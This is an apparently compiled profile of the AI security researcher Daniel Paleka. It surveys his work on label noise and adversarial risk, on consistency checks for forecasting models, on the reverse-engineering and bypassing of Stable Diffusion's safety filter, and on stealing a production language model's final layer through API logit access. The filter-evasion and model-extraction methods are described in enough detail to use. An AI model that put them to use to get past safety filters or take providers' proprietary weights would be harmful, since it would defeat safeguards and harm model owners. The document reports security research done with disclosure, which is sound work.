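# Daniel Paleka: research on language model security and AI forecasting, and the newsletter "AI Safety Takes"

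## From mathematics to attacks on AI systems: the work of 2022

Daniel Paleka researches AI safety, the study of how to keep AI systems from causing harm. His doctoral work at ETH Zurich mostly concerns the security of machine-learning models and how people measure what those models can do. He has co-written papers on attacks against commercial AI systems, and one of these papers won a best paper award in 2024 at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference. He and his co-authors have also proposed ways to test a model when nobody has the correct answers, and disputed claims that language models forecast events as well as people do. Since 2022 he has written a newsletter on AI safety research, first called "AI Safety Takes".

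### Training and career

Paleka appears to have started in competition mathematics. A contestant of his name won silver medals for Croatia at three International Mathematical Olympiads. The IMO's score tables list him with 22 points out of 42 in 2014, 20 in 2015 and 25 in 2016, the best Croatian score that year. This is almost certainly the same person, because the acknowledgements in Paleka's 2022 paper on wrong labels include Mislav Balunović, for checking a proof, and Domagoj Bradač, for discussing a lemma, and the names of both also appear on those Croatian teams.

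By July 2022 he was at ETH Zurich, where he joined the Secure and Private AI Lab (SPY Lab) under Florian Tramèr. Tramèr took his PhD at Stanford and spent a year at Google Brain. In *Florian Tramer*, his profile for the Foresight Institute, a science-funding non-profit, he describes his subject as the worst-case behaviour of large language models. SPY Lab says its members design attacks that probe how badly a system can fail, in order to make it safer. This approach comes from computer security, where good average performance is not enough because the attacker chooses the input.

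In *Florian Tramer*, a statement of his research interests for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks, Tramèr also asks how anyone could build a test set for a system with superhuman abilities if people do not know how to label the data, and how outsiders could audit systems that companies build in private. Paleka's papers address both questions.

In a late 2025 post, Paleka looked back on 34 newsletter posts written "during my PhD" (indexed in Reletter's *Daniel Paleka's Newsletter*). He was still a doctoral student in the spring of 2026. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026), which he co-wrote, lists his affiliation as ETH Zurich.

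### Some basic concepts

A language model works on text cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. As it processes the text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. The length of the list that represents each token is the model's hidden dimension. The last step converts the final list into a raw score, or logit, for every token that could come next. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities by raising the constant e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. For example, if there were only three candidate tokens, logits of 2, 1 and 0 would become probabilities of about 67%, 24% and 9%.

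Developers usually train such a model further on conversations in which the right response to a harmful request is to refuse. This kind of refusal is a learned tendency stored in the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), not a separate program that checks the model's inputs or outputs.

A probability forecast states how likely an event is, such as an 80% chance of rain tomorrow. The Brier score is the average, over all questions, of the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The 80% forecast scores 0.04 if it rains and 0.64 if it stays dry. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who answers 50% to every question scores 0.25.

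An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly to make a model get it wrong. With images, the change can be too small for a person to notice. Researchers have long puzzled over why accurate models have such weak spots, and Paleka's mathematical paper of 2022 examines one possible cause, mistakes in the training data.

### Memorised mistakes and adversarial examples

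Almost every large labelled dataset contains some wrong labels, known as label noise. A big neural network can fit every training label, including the wrong ones, which researchers call interpolation. Such a network often remains accurate on new data, which theorists call "benign overfitting". Paleka and Sanyal (2022), in *A law of adversarial risk, interpolation, and label noise*, showed that this overfitting is less benign than the name suggests. Amartya Sanyal was then a postdoctoral fellow at the ETH AI Center, and he and Paleka contributed equally.

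They measure harm by adversarial risk, the probability that a classifier gives some point within distance ρ of a random input x a label different from the true label of x. The distance ρ, called the perturbation budget, is the farthest an adversary can move the input.

The main theorem concerns a problem with two classes. The training set consists of m examples, drawn independently from a distribution μ, and each label is wrong with probability η. Choose any closed and bounded region C of the space of inputs that has positive probability, μ(C). Let N be its covering number, the smallest number of balls of radius ρ/2 that together cover C. Suppose that

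m ≥ (8N / (μ(C) · η)) · log(2N/δ).

Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, every classifier that interpolates the training set has an adversarial risk of at least μ(C)/4. If C contains all possible inputs, the risk is at least one quarter. This result does not depend on the type of model or how it was trained.

For example, suppose the inputs are numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1, the true label is always 0, and an adversary can move an input by up to 0.1. Suppose also that the training set wrongly labels the point 0.42 as 1. A classifier that interpolates must output 1 at 0.42, but it can output 0 everywhere else, so its accuracy on fresh inputs is effectively perfect. Yet the adversary can push any input between 0.32 and 0.52 onto 0.42, so this one memorised mistake makes a fifth of all inputs vulnerable.

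More data makes this worse. If the line is divided into ten intervals of length 0.1 and 5% of labels are wrong, the chance that a given interval contains no mislabelled point among 1,000 training examples is 0.995 to the power of 1,000, or about 0.7%. The probability that all ten intervals contain one is therefore at least 93%, and in that case every input has a memorised mistake within 0.1 of it. Because the general formula covers every distribution, it gives a weaker result here, requiring about 9,000 examples and guaranteeing a risk of only a quarter.

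In the general case, the mislabelled points could fall anywhere, including places where hardly any inputs lie. Paleka and Sanyal get around this by proving that there is always a set of balls that together hold much of the probability, each dense enough that, with enough samples, label noise puts a wrongly labelled point in it. The inputs around that point then become vulnerable. Sanyal and other colleagues had proved an earlier version in 2021, but they had to assume that such balls exist and that each contains a single class. The 2022 theorem drops both assumptions, which real image collections may not satisfy.

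The theorem does not explain the fragility of actual networks, as the paper acknowledges. The covering number grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. For MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits with 784 pixels each, a rough calculation at a perturbation budget of 0.2 gives a requirement of more than 10^784 training images, but experiments had already shown the effect with 50,000. Assuming that real images occupy only a few dimensions of the space does not solve the problem. For CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the measured errors would fit the formula only if the photographs varied in fewer than two dimensions, which is not credible.

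Paleka and Sanyal also give a counterexample showing that a sharper proof would not close the gap. Its inputs lie on a sphere in d dimensions. When d is large, random points on the sphere are far apart, so a classifier can give each mislabelled point its own tiny region that almost no other input comes near. Even with 1.01^d training examples, some classifier fits all the wrong labels and has almost no adversarial risk. Any stronger guarantee therefore has to assume something about the data or the model.

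They think the missing ingredient is inductive bias, a learning method's preference for some solutions over others that fit the data equally well. They build a toy problem in which the data lie on a line. One family of classifiers isolates each mislabeled point in a sliver and stays robust, while another draws a wide region around it, just off the line, and does not. They suspect that neural networks resemble the second family. For networks with a single hidden layer, they conjecture that a number of samples polynomial, rather than exponential, in the dimension and the number of neurons is enough to guarantee a constant risk. In 2022 they had some supporting experiments but no proof.

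### Random errors and human errors

The theorem assumes uniform noise, meaning every label has the same chance of being wrong. An attacker who poisons a data set can do more damage by choosing which labels to corrupt, but not much more. Paleka and Sanyal proved that uniform noise yields at least half the adversarial risk that the best poisoner can achieve, provided the adversary facing the uniformly corrupted model can move inputs twice as far and the training set is larger by a logarithmic factor. The reasoning is similar to that for collecting a full set of picture cards, where someone who draws at random eventually gets every card but needs somewhat more draws than someone who picks.

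Human labelling mistakes turned out to be much milder than uniform noise. Paleka and Sanyal used versions of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (a similar collection with a hundred classes) that human annotators had relabelled. The annotators mislabelled about 9% of the images in CIFAR-10 and about 40% in CIFAR-100. The researchers trained ResNet34 networks until they fitted every label, and did the same with clean labels and with uniform noise at matching rates. Then they attacked all the models with a standard method.

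On both datasets, uniform noise reduced robustness more than the human errors did. On CIFAR-10, the network that had memorised the human errors was almost as robust as the one trained on clean labels.

They attribute this to people mislabelling odd images. Many data sets have a long tail of rare, atypical examples, and memorising a wrong label on one of them makes few ordinary inputs vulnerable because few lie nearby. They prove that this can happen for a simple artificial distribution. The evidence from real images is indirect. The mislabelled CIFAR-10 images had higher memorisation scores, which measure how much worse a model does on an example when training leaves it out, and a high score suggests an unusual image. The experiment covers one architecture and two related data sets, so it does not settle how human errors behave in general, but it is a reason not to use the theorem to predict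 how careless annotators will affect a model.

### The filter in Stable Diffusion

Paleka's second work of 2022 was about the safety filter of an image generator, not mathematics. In August of that year, the company Stability AI released Stable Diffusion, a program that generates images from a written description, for anyone to download. It included a filter to block explicit images, but nobody had documented how the filter worked. In *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter*, Rando, Paleka and colleagues (2022) worked it out from the code. (Red-teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses.) The first author was Javier Rando, another doctoral student of Tramèr's, and the other authors were Paleka, David Lindner, Lennart Heim and Tramèr.

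The filter checks each image after the program has made it and before the user sees it. It uses CLIP, an OpenAI model that converts images and text into embeddings, lists of numbers arranged so that a picture and a fitting caption are close together. The filter computes the new image's embedding and measures its cosine similarity (how nearly two lists of numbers point in the same direction) to each of 17 stored embeddings. Each stored embedding represents an unwanted concept and has its own threshold. If any similarity exceeds its threshold, the user gets a black picture. If the image is close to one of three additional "special care" concepts, the filter lowers all 17 thresholds.

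The developers had published the embeddings of these concepts but not the words behind them. Rando and colleagues recovered the words much as one cracks a weak password, by computing the embeddings of many likely candidates and looking for matches. They found 15 of the 17 exactly and came very close on the other two. After the paper came out, they learned that a plain list was already available in a little-known online repository of LAION, an organisation that publishes data sets for training image models. The list confirmed their reconstruction.

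All 17 concepts referred to nudity or sexual content, and the three special ones to children. The list did not include violence or gore, and in the researchers' trials such images passed the filter, including violent images of children. The stricter thresholds did not block them because they applied only to the sexual concepts. The program also did not restrict realistic pictures of real public figures, which OpenAI's rival system DALL·E prohibited at the time. Users could get even sexual content past the filter without much effort.

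The filter also blocked harmless pictures. When the researchers asked for a photograph of Donald Trump jumping into a pool in a swimsuit, it rejected 8 of 15 attempts. It rejected none when they replaced him with Joe Biden, Penélope Cruz, "a man" or "a woman". CLIP happened to place pictures of Trump near one of the forbidden concepts. Fifteen attempts are too few to estimate an error rate, and the researchers did not claim to have tested the filter exhaustively, but the case shows that even a short list of forbidden concepts can have effects its makers did not foresee.

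Rando and colleagues drew on an old principle of computer security, that a system should stay safe even if everyone knows how it works. Because the list of blocked concepts was hidden, developers who built Stable Diffusion into their own products could not tell that the filter ignored violence, and so had no reason to add a filter for it. A hidden list could also be used for censorship without anyone noticing. They made a similar criticism of OpenAI, which had described DALL·E's filter only in outline. They asked developers to document safety features and their known failures, to name a contact for people who find new ones, and to release models in stages. Stability AI had gone from a controlled release for researchers to a public one in 12 days, and had added the filter only three days before the public release. Rando and colleagues also thought that removing unwanted material from the training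 data would probably do more than any filter on the output.

The researchers sent their findings to the Stable Diffusion team, which agreed that the filter was far from perfect and said it had hidden the concepts to spare users from explicit words. Rando and colleagues accepted this as a fair reason but not a sufficient one. They have the better case on whether to publish the list, because outsiders can reconstruct it by guessing words. Hiding it therefore protected very little, and it kept honest developers from knowing what the filter blocked. Their broader claim, that openness brings in outside help and improves filters over time, rests mostly on the analogy with computer security, and a single filter is not enough to establish it.

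Defences have since become more varied. The 2024 survey *Attacks and Defenses for Generative Diffusion Models* covers filters like the one Rando and colleagues reverse-engineered, as well as tools that check the user's prompt and methods that erase a concept from the model itself.

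## Testing models whose answers nobody can check: consistency checks, 2023 and 2024

The researchers who tested Stable Diffusion's filter could tell when it failed, because anyone can see that a picture is violent. But people cannot judge the moves of chess programs, which play far better than any human, or check a forecast about 2040 before then. In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) asked how to find errors in a model that outperforms the people judging it. Lukas Fluri, also at ETH Zurich, and Paleka contributed equally.

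They proposed comparing the model's answers with each other. In one of their examples, a model gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the 2026 football World Cup. It should also give Argentina at least a 50% chance of getting through the group stage, because a team can't win the tournament otherwise. If it answers 40%, at least one of the two numbers is wrong, and a person can see that without knowing anything about football.

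A consistency check pairs a relation P between inputs with a relation Q between answers. It is valid if the true answers must satisfy Q whenever the inputs satisfy P. If a model's answers to such inputs violate Q even once, at least one answer must be wrong, although the check does not show which. Passing proves much less, because consistent answers can still be wrong. For example, a model that gave Argentina a 1% chance of winning the tournament and a 2% chance of surviving the group stage would pass, but its forecasts would almost certainly be wrong.

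Adversarial examples fit the same scheme, with P as the relation "these two images look the same" and Q as "they have the same label". Fluri and colleagues extended the idea to richer relations and to tasks where nobody has the ground truth.

### Chess positions, forecasts and bail

They first tested Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program that plays at a superhuman level. It rates each position from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win). The rules of chess imply that some positions must have equal ratings. For example, the rating should not change when a player makes the only legal move, or when a board without pawns or castling is rotated or reflected. The other two checks compared ratings before and after swapping the colours of the two sides, and before and after playing the move Leela recommended.

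Fluri and colleagues ran the rotation and reflection check on 200,000 artificial positions and each of the other three on 400,000 positions from a database of games. Leela was consistent most of the time. Rotations and reflections changed its rating by more than 0.05 in 20.2% of positions, but by more than 0.5 in only 0.09%, or about 180 positions. Swapping the colours changed it by more than 0.25 in about one position in 10,000. A few errors were drastic. In a position from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a rook move. After that move, its estimate fell to zero, because the move let White force checkmate.

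When the researchers let Leela search eight times as many positions before giving a rating, failures fell by a factor of only 3 to 6.6. They also replaced random sampling with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly alters the positions that produce the largest contradictions. It found up to nine times as many serious failures, although fewer very small ones. A low failure rate on ordinary positions is therefore a poor guide to what an opponent could find. Stockfish, another superhuman program that searches in a different way, also failed each type of check on some positions.

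The second subject was forecasting. In 2023 Fluri and colleagues tested GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4, then OpenAI's main models, on 380 questions in 1,220 variants. They used four checks:

- **Negation:** the probabilities that an event will happen and that it will not must add up to 1.
- **Paraphrase:** rewording a question must not change the answer.
- **Monotonicity:** some quantities can move in only one direction. The men's 100-metre record, for instance, cannot get slower between 2028 and 2032.
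- **Bayes' rule:** the probability of A given B, times the probability of B, must equal the probability of B given A, times the probability of A.

The researchers scored each violation from 0 to 1 and called it strong if it exceeded 0.2. GPT-4 produced strong violations in 10.9% of negation pairs, 12.5% of paraphrase sets, 16.0% of monotonicity series and 58.8% of sets testing Bayes' rule. GPT-3.5-turbo did worse on all four, with 52.6% on negation and 68.6% on Bayes' rule. Chance variation between runs did not explain most of these violations. When the researchers asked the models the same question four times, they found less than a fifth as many strong violations as in the paraphrase test.

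The Bayes figure looks worse than it is, however, because the percentages are not comparable across checks. The Bayes score was the square root of the gap between the two products, so a gap of 0.04 counted as strong, while for negation the gap had to exceed 0.2. There were also only 51 Bayes sets.

Fluri and colleagues also tested whether fixing one kind of inconsistency would fix others. They instructed GPT-4 to write down the opposite of each question and answer the two together. Strong negation violations fell from 10.9% to 2.9%, but strong paraphrase violations rose from 12.5% to 17.3%, and the Bayes results did not improve. They saw this as slight evidence that a model can improve on one check without becoming more consistent overall. This matters because developers can train against only a finite list of checks.

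The third subject was law. The researchers made ten altered versions of the records of each of 1,560 criminal suspects in the United States, making the criminal history clearly better or worse and leaving everything else unchanged. They then asked GPT-3.5-turbo whether to grant bail. In 78 cases (5%), the model refused bail to the original suspect but granted it to the same suspect with a worse record. In another experiment, a smaller model predicted whether a case involved a human-rights violation. Rewording a random fact seldom changed its prediction, but rewording the fact the model weighted most reversed half of its "no violation" predictions.

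Some apparent contradictions may come from flaws in the check. Two questions meant as paraphrases can describe slightly different events, and the researchers acknowledged that they could have missed some of these mismatches when they reviewed the pairs by hand. The method also assumes that the answers do not affect the outcome. If people act on a forecast and change what happens, two forecasts that look contradictory may each be right in its own circumstances.

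### Putting a price on inconsistency

The 2023 work used a different scale for each check, so the results were hard to add up or compare. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) proposed money as a common unit. Paleka started and led the project. Abhimanyu Pallavi Sudhir of the University of Warwick contributed equally and developed the metrics with him.

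Suppose a forecaster gives the Democrats and the Republicans each a 60% chance of winning the same presidential election, and accepts bets at those odds. A bettor can sell the forecaster two tickets for 60 cents each, one paying $1 if the Democrats win and the other paying $1 if the Republicans win. The bettor collects $1.20 and pays out at most $1. This guaranteed profit is called arbitrage, and philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book.

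A bookmaker who never changed the odds could lose an unlimited amount this way, so the loss would not measure how inconsistent the odds were. Paleka and colleagues therefore imagine a market maker whose prices move as people trade. A trader who moves the price of an event from p to p′ earns log p′ − log p if the event happens, and log(1 − p′) − log(1 − p) if it does not. The arbitrage metric is the largest profit a trader can guarantee by moving the forecaster's prices.

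Take a forecaster that gives 0.5 to an event and 0.6 to its negation. A trader moves the two prices to p and 1 − p, which add up to 1. If the event happens, the trader earns 2 log p − log(0.5 × 0.4). If it does not, the trader earns 2 log(1 − p) − log(0.5 × 0.6). The guaranteed profit is highest where the two are equal, at p ≈ 0.45, and comes to about 0.01. For any forecasts a for the event and b for its negation, the same steps give

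V(a, b) = −2 log(√(a(1 − b)) + √((1 − a)b)).

Forecasts of 0.89 and 0.01 also miss a sum of 1 by 0.1, so the 2023 measure would have scored them the same as 0.5 and 0.6. The new metric gives them about 0.057, more than five times the score for 0.5 and 0.6, because differences near certainty matter more to a bettor. A forecast of 0.01 for the negation implies odds of 99 to 1 on the event, while a forecast of 0.89 for the event implies odds of only about 8 to 1.

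Language models rarely give the same number twice, so they would all fail a test that required perfect consistency. Paleka and colleagues counted a check as failed only if the metric reached 0.01, the score of the 0.5 and 0.6 pair. They also defined a "frequentist" metric, which compares the inconsistency with the random error of a forecaster that estimates probabilities by running a good simulation of the world a limited number of times.

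### Ten checks and what they predict

The researchers applied both metrics to ten checks. In the table, F is the forecaster's probability. The last two columns give the correlation, across forecasters, between the arbitrage metric and the Brier score. Lower is better for both measures, so a positive correlation means more consistent forecasters also tended to be more accurate.

| Check | What must hold | Market questions | News questions |
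|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | F(P) + F(not P) = 1 | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Paraphrase | F(P) = F(Q) if P and Q mean the same | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Consequence | F(P) ≤ F(Q) if P implies Q | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| AndOr | F(P) + F(Q) = F(P or Q) + F(P and Q) | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| And | F(P and Q) is at most the smaller of F(P) and F(Q), and at least F(P) + F(Q) − 1 | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Or | F(P or Q) is at least the larger of F(P) and F(Q), and at most their sum | 0.14 | −0.24 |
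| But | F(P or Q) = F(P) + F(Q and not P) | 0.20 | 0.63 |
| Cond | F(P) × F(Q given P) = F(P and Q) | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| CondCond | the same rule for a chain of three events | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| ExpEvidence | F(P) is the average of F(P given Q) and F(P given not Q), weighted by F(Q) and 1 − F(Q) | 0.20 | −0.11 |
| All ten | | 0.62 | 0.49 |

To get these figures, Paleka and colleagues needed questions that already had answers. They took 242 from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold and used another 1,000 that language models had written from news articles. (The news-based questions later turned out to have flaws.) GPT-4o then combined the questions into logically related sets. Random combinations would have produced absurd questions, such as one about SpaceX's value given the size of Sri Lanka's rice harvest, so a model first rated how relevant the questions were to each other, and the researchers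 kept the highest-rated combinations. Another model call rejected sets that did not have the intended logical form. Forecasters saw each question without the related ones.

The fifteen forecasters were 2024 models such as GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1, and most were tested both with and without written reasoning. None was close to consistent. OpenAI's o1-mini, an early reasoning model, failed 58% of the negation checks on market questions.

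The correlations are promising but rest on few data points. The researchers left out forecasters that did worse than always answering 50%, because including them would have made the correlation look stronger. They warned that the remaining selection was too limited to guarantee the same pattern in future models, and that better models tend to be both more consistent and more accurate. To show how much general ability might explain, they also correlated the Brier scores with the models' error rates on college-level questions from MMLU, a general knowledge test. Those correlations were 0.55 for market questions and 0.38 for news questions. The total arbitrage score correlated only slightly more strongly with the Brier scores, at 0.62 and 0.49, while the total frequentist score correlated clearly more strongly, at 0.85 and 0.66.

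The 0.92 figure is the highest of many, so it may be partly luck. But both checks on conditional probabilities did well on both sets of questions, which is unlikely to happen by luck alone. Negation, the simplest check, gave a result in the wrong direction on news questions.

### More consistent without being more accurate

If consistent forecasters tend to be accurate, making a forecaster more consistent might improve its forecasts. Sudhir designed a program called ArbitrageForecaster to test this idea. The trader's calculation produces corrected prices (0.45 and 0.55 in the example above) as well as a profit. ArbitrageForecaster takes a question, generates a related one, gets an ordinary forecaster's answers to both, and returns the corrected answer to the first.

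One round does not guarantee consistency, even on the check the program uses. If a forecaster answers 0.5 to a question, 0.6 to a paraphrase and 0.7 to a paraphrase of the paraphrase, the program still returns different answers to the first two, about 0.55 and 0.65. Applying the program to its own output helps but is expensive. With all ten checks, the researchers estimated that one round would cost 2 cents a question and four rounds $2,500. They therefore ran only a few versions, all with the small model GPT-4o-mini.

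Four rounds of correction for negation cut the share of failed negation checks on news questions from 43% to 9%. But the forecasts got worse, and their Brier score rose from 0.185 to 0.201. Violations of the conditional check doubled, and the total over all ten checks rose by half. Correcting for paraphrases improved the Brier score to 0.175, and correcting for expected evidence improved it to 0.173. Paleka and colleagues concluded that the method made forecasters more consistent on the checks it used, but did not reliably improve their accuracy or their consistency on other checks.

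This limits what a good consistency score can show. The correlations in the table come from models that nobody had trained to pass these checks. Once developers train on the checks, a model could learn to pass them without forecasting any better. Paleka and colleagues give the extreme example of a forecaster that answers 50% to every question. It passes the negation, paraphrase and expected-evidence checks perfectly, though its answers carry no information. It fails the conditional check, since 0.5 × 0.5 is not 0.5, and the researchers expected that passing many different checks at once would be hard without a coherent picture of the world. They also suggested having a second model search for checks that the first is likely to fail.

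### The 2028 benchmark and newer models

The checks are most useful for questions that will not have answers for years. Paleka and colleagues published 900 questions due to resolve by the end of 2028, such as whether Switzerland will hold a referendum on joining the European Union, and built 3,000 consistency checks from them. GPT-4o, answering with written reasoning, failed 49% of the negation checks and 66% of the conditional ones. A model trained on these questions cannot memorise the answers, because there are none yet. It could still learn to answer them consistently, so the researchers suggested that a later version of the question set should keep some questions secret.

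Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) used the benchmark in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future* to study how forecasting training affects consistency. They trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on about 50,000 forecasting questions made from news stories. The training rewarded accurate and well-judged forecasts but not consistency. Arbitrage violations on the 2028 questions still fell by 15% overall, according to the detailed results (the main text gives 44%). The And check improved by 75%, but the negation check got 46% worse.

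How consistent newer models look depends heavily on the test. Yang, Mahns and colleagues report in *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) that most of the models they tested did very well on two simple checks. One used mutually exclusive outcomes, and the other used outcomes where one implies another, such as Bitcoin ending 2026 above $220,000 and above $200,000. Both checks compare outcomes of a single event, which is probably easier than keeping answers to separate questions consistent.

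Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, found more inconsistency when they asked each question in a separate session. They gave 15 models the recent returns of a stock and asked for the probability that the next day's return would fall in various ranges. They then computed the largest profit a bettor could guarantee against all 14 answers at once, rather than testing selected rules. This profit ranged from about 0.002 per dollar staked for the most consistent model to 0.2 for the least consistent. Inconsistency grew when the questions had richer logical connections, and irrelevant details in the prompt could increase it tenfold.

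The models' consistency ranking closely matched their Brier score ranking, with a correlation of 0.91. This result, from newer models and a more complete test, supports the 2024 finding. But the Brier scores ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216, so the accuracy ranking depends on small differences, and some models' training data may have covered the test period.

Andrews and Sarkar also stress that a coherent forecaster can be inaccurate. A forecaster that is certain every stock will rise by exactly 150% is perfectly coherent. The underlying theorem, by mathematician Bruno de Finetti, guarantees only that probabilities that allow no Dutch book fit some possible distribution, which may be a terrible one. In *Revealed Rationality* (2026), Isaiah Andrews therefore proposes using coherence in training only alongside other signals.

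Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, returned to the problem that ArbitrageForecaster had not solved. They gave GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model from November 2025, access to web search, but its forecasts were still inconsistent. The probabilities it gave for an event and for the event's negation typically added up to a total about 0.2 away from 1.

They illustrate the difficulty with a model that gives a candidate a 40% chance of winning by at least one point and a 50% chance of winning by at least five. The second outcome cannot be more likely than the first, and the smallest correction sets both to 45%. Whether this improves both forecasts depends on the true probabilities, which cannot be inferred from the forecasts alone. If the true probabilities are 50% and 40%, both forecasts improve. If they are 40% and 30%, the first forecast was already right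 and the correction makes it wrong.

Forcing GPT-5.1's forecasts to be consistent in this way improved their Brier score by only 2.8%. Yuan and colleagues then trained a smaller model to read GPT-5.1's reasoning on a whole group of related questions and revise the probabilities. On questions published after the smaller model's training, the revisions improved the Brier score by 9.3% and reduced inconsistency by 82–90%, depending on the check. Part of that gain comes from using more forecasts, since averaging ten separate runs on the same question improved the score by 6.6%. Without the written reasoning, the trained model improved the score by only 2.7%, about as much as forcing consistency did.

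## Extracting model weights and locating refusal: security work from 2024 to 2026

A consistency check needs only a model's answers, so outsiders can run it even when the owner keeps everything else about the model secret. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) showed in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* that similar access can also expose some of that secret information. They recovered one layer of commercial language models from the models' responses. This was the first time anyone had extracted precise information about the parameters of such a model, and the paper won an award at ICML.

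Nicholas Carlini, then at Google DeepMind, was the first of 14 authors, and Paleka was the second. Paleka's GitHub account hosts the supplementary code for testing versions of the attack that work without access to any probabilities, so he probably worked on that part.

### Why a model's outputs reveal its hidden dimension

Companies such as OpenAI sell access to their models through an API, an interface that lets other programs send text and receive the model's output. The weights stay on the companies' servers, and the companies often do not publish even a model's size.

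The last layer of a language model is a table of weights, W, with one row for each token in the vocabulary and one column for each hidden dimension. Multiplying W by the final list of activations gives the logits. Suppose a tiny model has a vocabulary of 5 tokens and a hidden dimension of 2. Each computation ends with two numbers, a and b, and W might turn them into the five logits

(a, b, a + b, a − b, 2a + b).

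If one prompt produces a = 1 and b = 2, the logits are (1, 2, 3, −1, 4). If a second produces a = 3 and b = 1, they are (3, 1, 4, 2, 7). If a third produces a = 2 and b = −1, they are (2, −1, 1, 3, 3), which is the second list minus the first. These points all lie in one plane of the five-dimensional space, because a and b determine all five logits. More prompts would only add points in the same plane. Someone who sees only the logits can therefore find the hidden dimension by counting how many of the lists are independent of each other, which is never more than 2 here, however many prompts they try.

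Real models work the same way, with vocabularies of tens of thousands of tokens and hidden dimensions in the thousands. Rounding errors push the points slightly off the surface, so Carlini and colleagues looked for a sudden drop in the singular values, which measure how far the points spread in each independent direction. For the open model Pythia-1.4B, the drop came at almost exactly 2,048, the model's hidden dimension. Their estimates were within one of the correct dimension for five of six open models. For the sixth, GPT-2 Small, they got 757 instead of 768, and found that the model effectively uses only 757 of its dimensions.

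The attacker can also recover W itself from the same data, up to a linear transformation. In the small example, the attacker learns which plane the logits occupy but not which axes the model uses within it. A model that doubled a and halved the weights multiplying it would produce identical logits. Carlini and colleagues proved that no number of queries can remove this kind of ambiguity. The attack also recovers none of the earlier layers. In their post on the work, *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), they explain that the argument fails after a single nonlinear step, so a direct extension to the whole model is unlikely.

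### Costs and disclosure

No commercial API returned complete logits, but OpenAI and Google let users see the probabilities of the top few tokens and adjust the scores of chosen tokens. Users could combine these two features to recover the remaining logits. OpenAI allowed the researchers to try the attack on five of its models.

| OpenAI model | Hidden dimension | Cost of finding it | Cost of extracting the final layer |
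|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed that all five dimensions were correct and asked the researchers not to publish the last two. They extracted the full layer only from ada and babbage, two older models that OpenAI has since retired, and spent less than $20 in total. When the extracted weights were aligned with the real ones by the best linear transformation, the typical error in a weight was below 0.001. The researchers then deleted the data.

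The researchers had known the basic idea since 2020, but realised only in October 2023 that it would work on commercial APIs. They notified the affected companies that December and waited the customary 90 days. Google then restricted queries that combine the two features, and OpenAI did the same on 3 March 2024. These changes make the attack much more expensive but not impossible. Anthropic's models were not vulnerable because it had never let users adjust token scores.

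### How much one layer matters

The final layer holds a small share of a large model's weights. In LLaMA 65B, an open model with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and a hidden dimension of 8,192, it has about 262 million weights, or 0.4% of the total. Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical use for the stolen layer. The hidden dimension is more informative because it tends to rise with the total number of parameters, which companies often keep secret.

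Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024) independently discovered the same weakness and published an estimate of gpt-3.5-turbo's secret hidden dimension, about 4,096, in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* the same month. They thought providers might do well to leave the leak open, because each model's logits lie on a different surface, which customers could use to check which model a company is running and whether the company has changed it without telling them.

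An attacker who has found this surface can also forge outputs that lie on it, which weakens it as proof of origin. In a later paper, *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (2025), the same three researchers used a more specific pattern. Nearly all current models rescale their final activations to a fixed length before applying W. In the two-dimensional example, this would put every pair (a, b) on a circle, and W would stretch the circle into an ellipse within the plane. Among four open models, each model's outputs lay closer to its own ellipse than to the others' by several orders of magnitude. The ellipse is much harder to extract than the plane. With a hidden dimension of 4,096, extracting it takes about 8.4 million complete lists of logits, compared with slightly more than 4,096 for the plane, and the amount of calculation grows with the sixth power of the dimension.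 Finlayson and colleagues extracted the ellipse of a model with a hidden dimension of 64.

Other work has found structure beyond the last layer. In *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models* (2025), Golowich and colleagues tabulated the logits that models give along many continuations of many opening texts. These tables were also close to low rank, meaning that the predictions after one opening are roughly a weighted sum of the predictions after others. In *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank* (2025), they used this property to develop a theory of how to learn a model from its logits. The result shows what is possible in principle, since it assumes much fuller access than companies normally give.

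Carlini and colleagues had left open whether attacks like theirs threaten developers more than distillation, which means training a new model on an existing model's outputs. Nie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence in *Identified-Set Geometry of Distributional Model Extraction under Top-K Censored API Access*. They trained a small Qwen3 model on school mathematics, which raised its test score from 4.0% to 44.6%, then tried to transfer this gain to a copy of the original model. Training the copy on the logits of the top few tokens transferred 12% of the gain, compared with 56% for complete logits and 96% for the trained model's written solutions. The experiment used only one small model, and the copy started from the same weights, but it suggests that ordinary text poses a greater risk than logits to a company worried about rivals copying its model's abilities.

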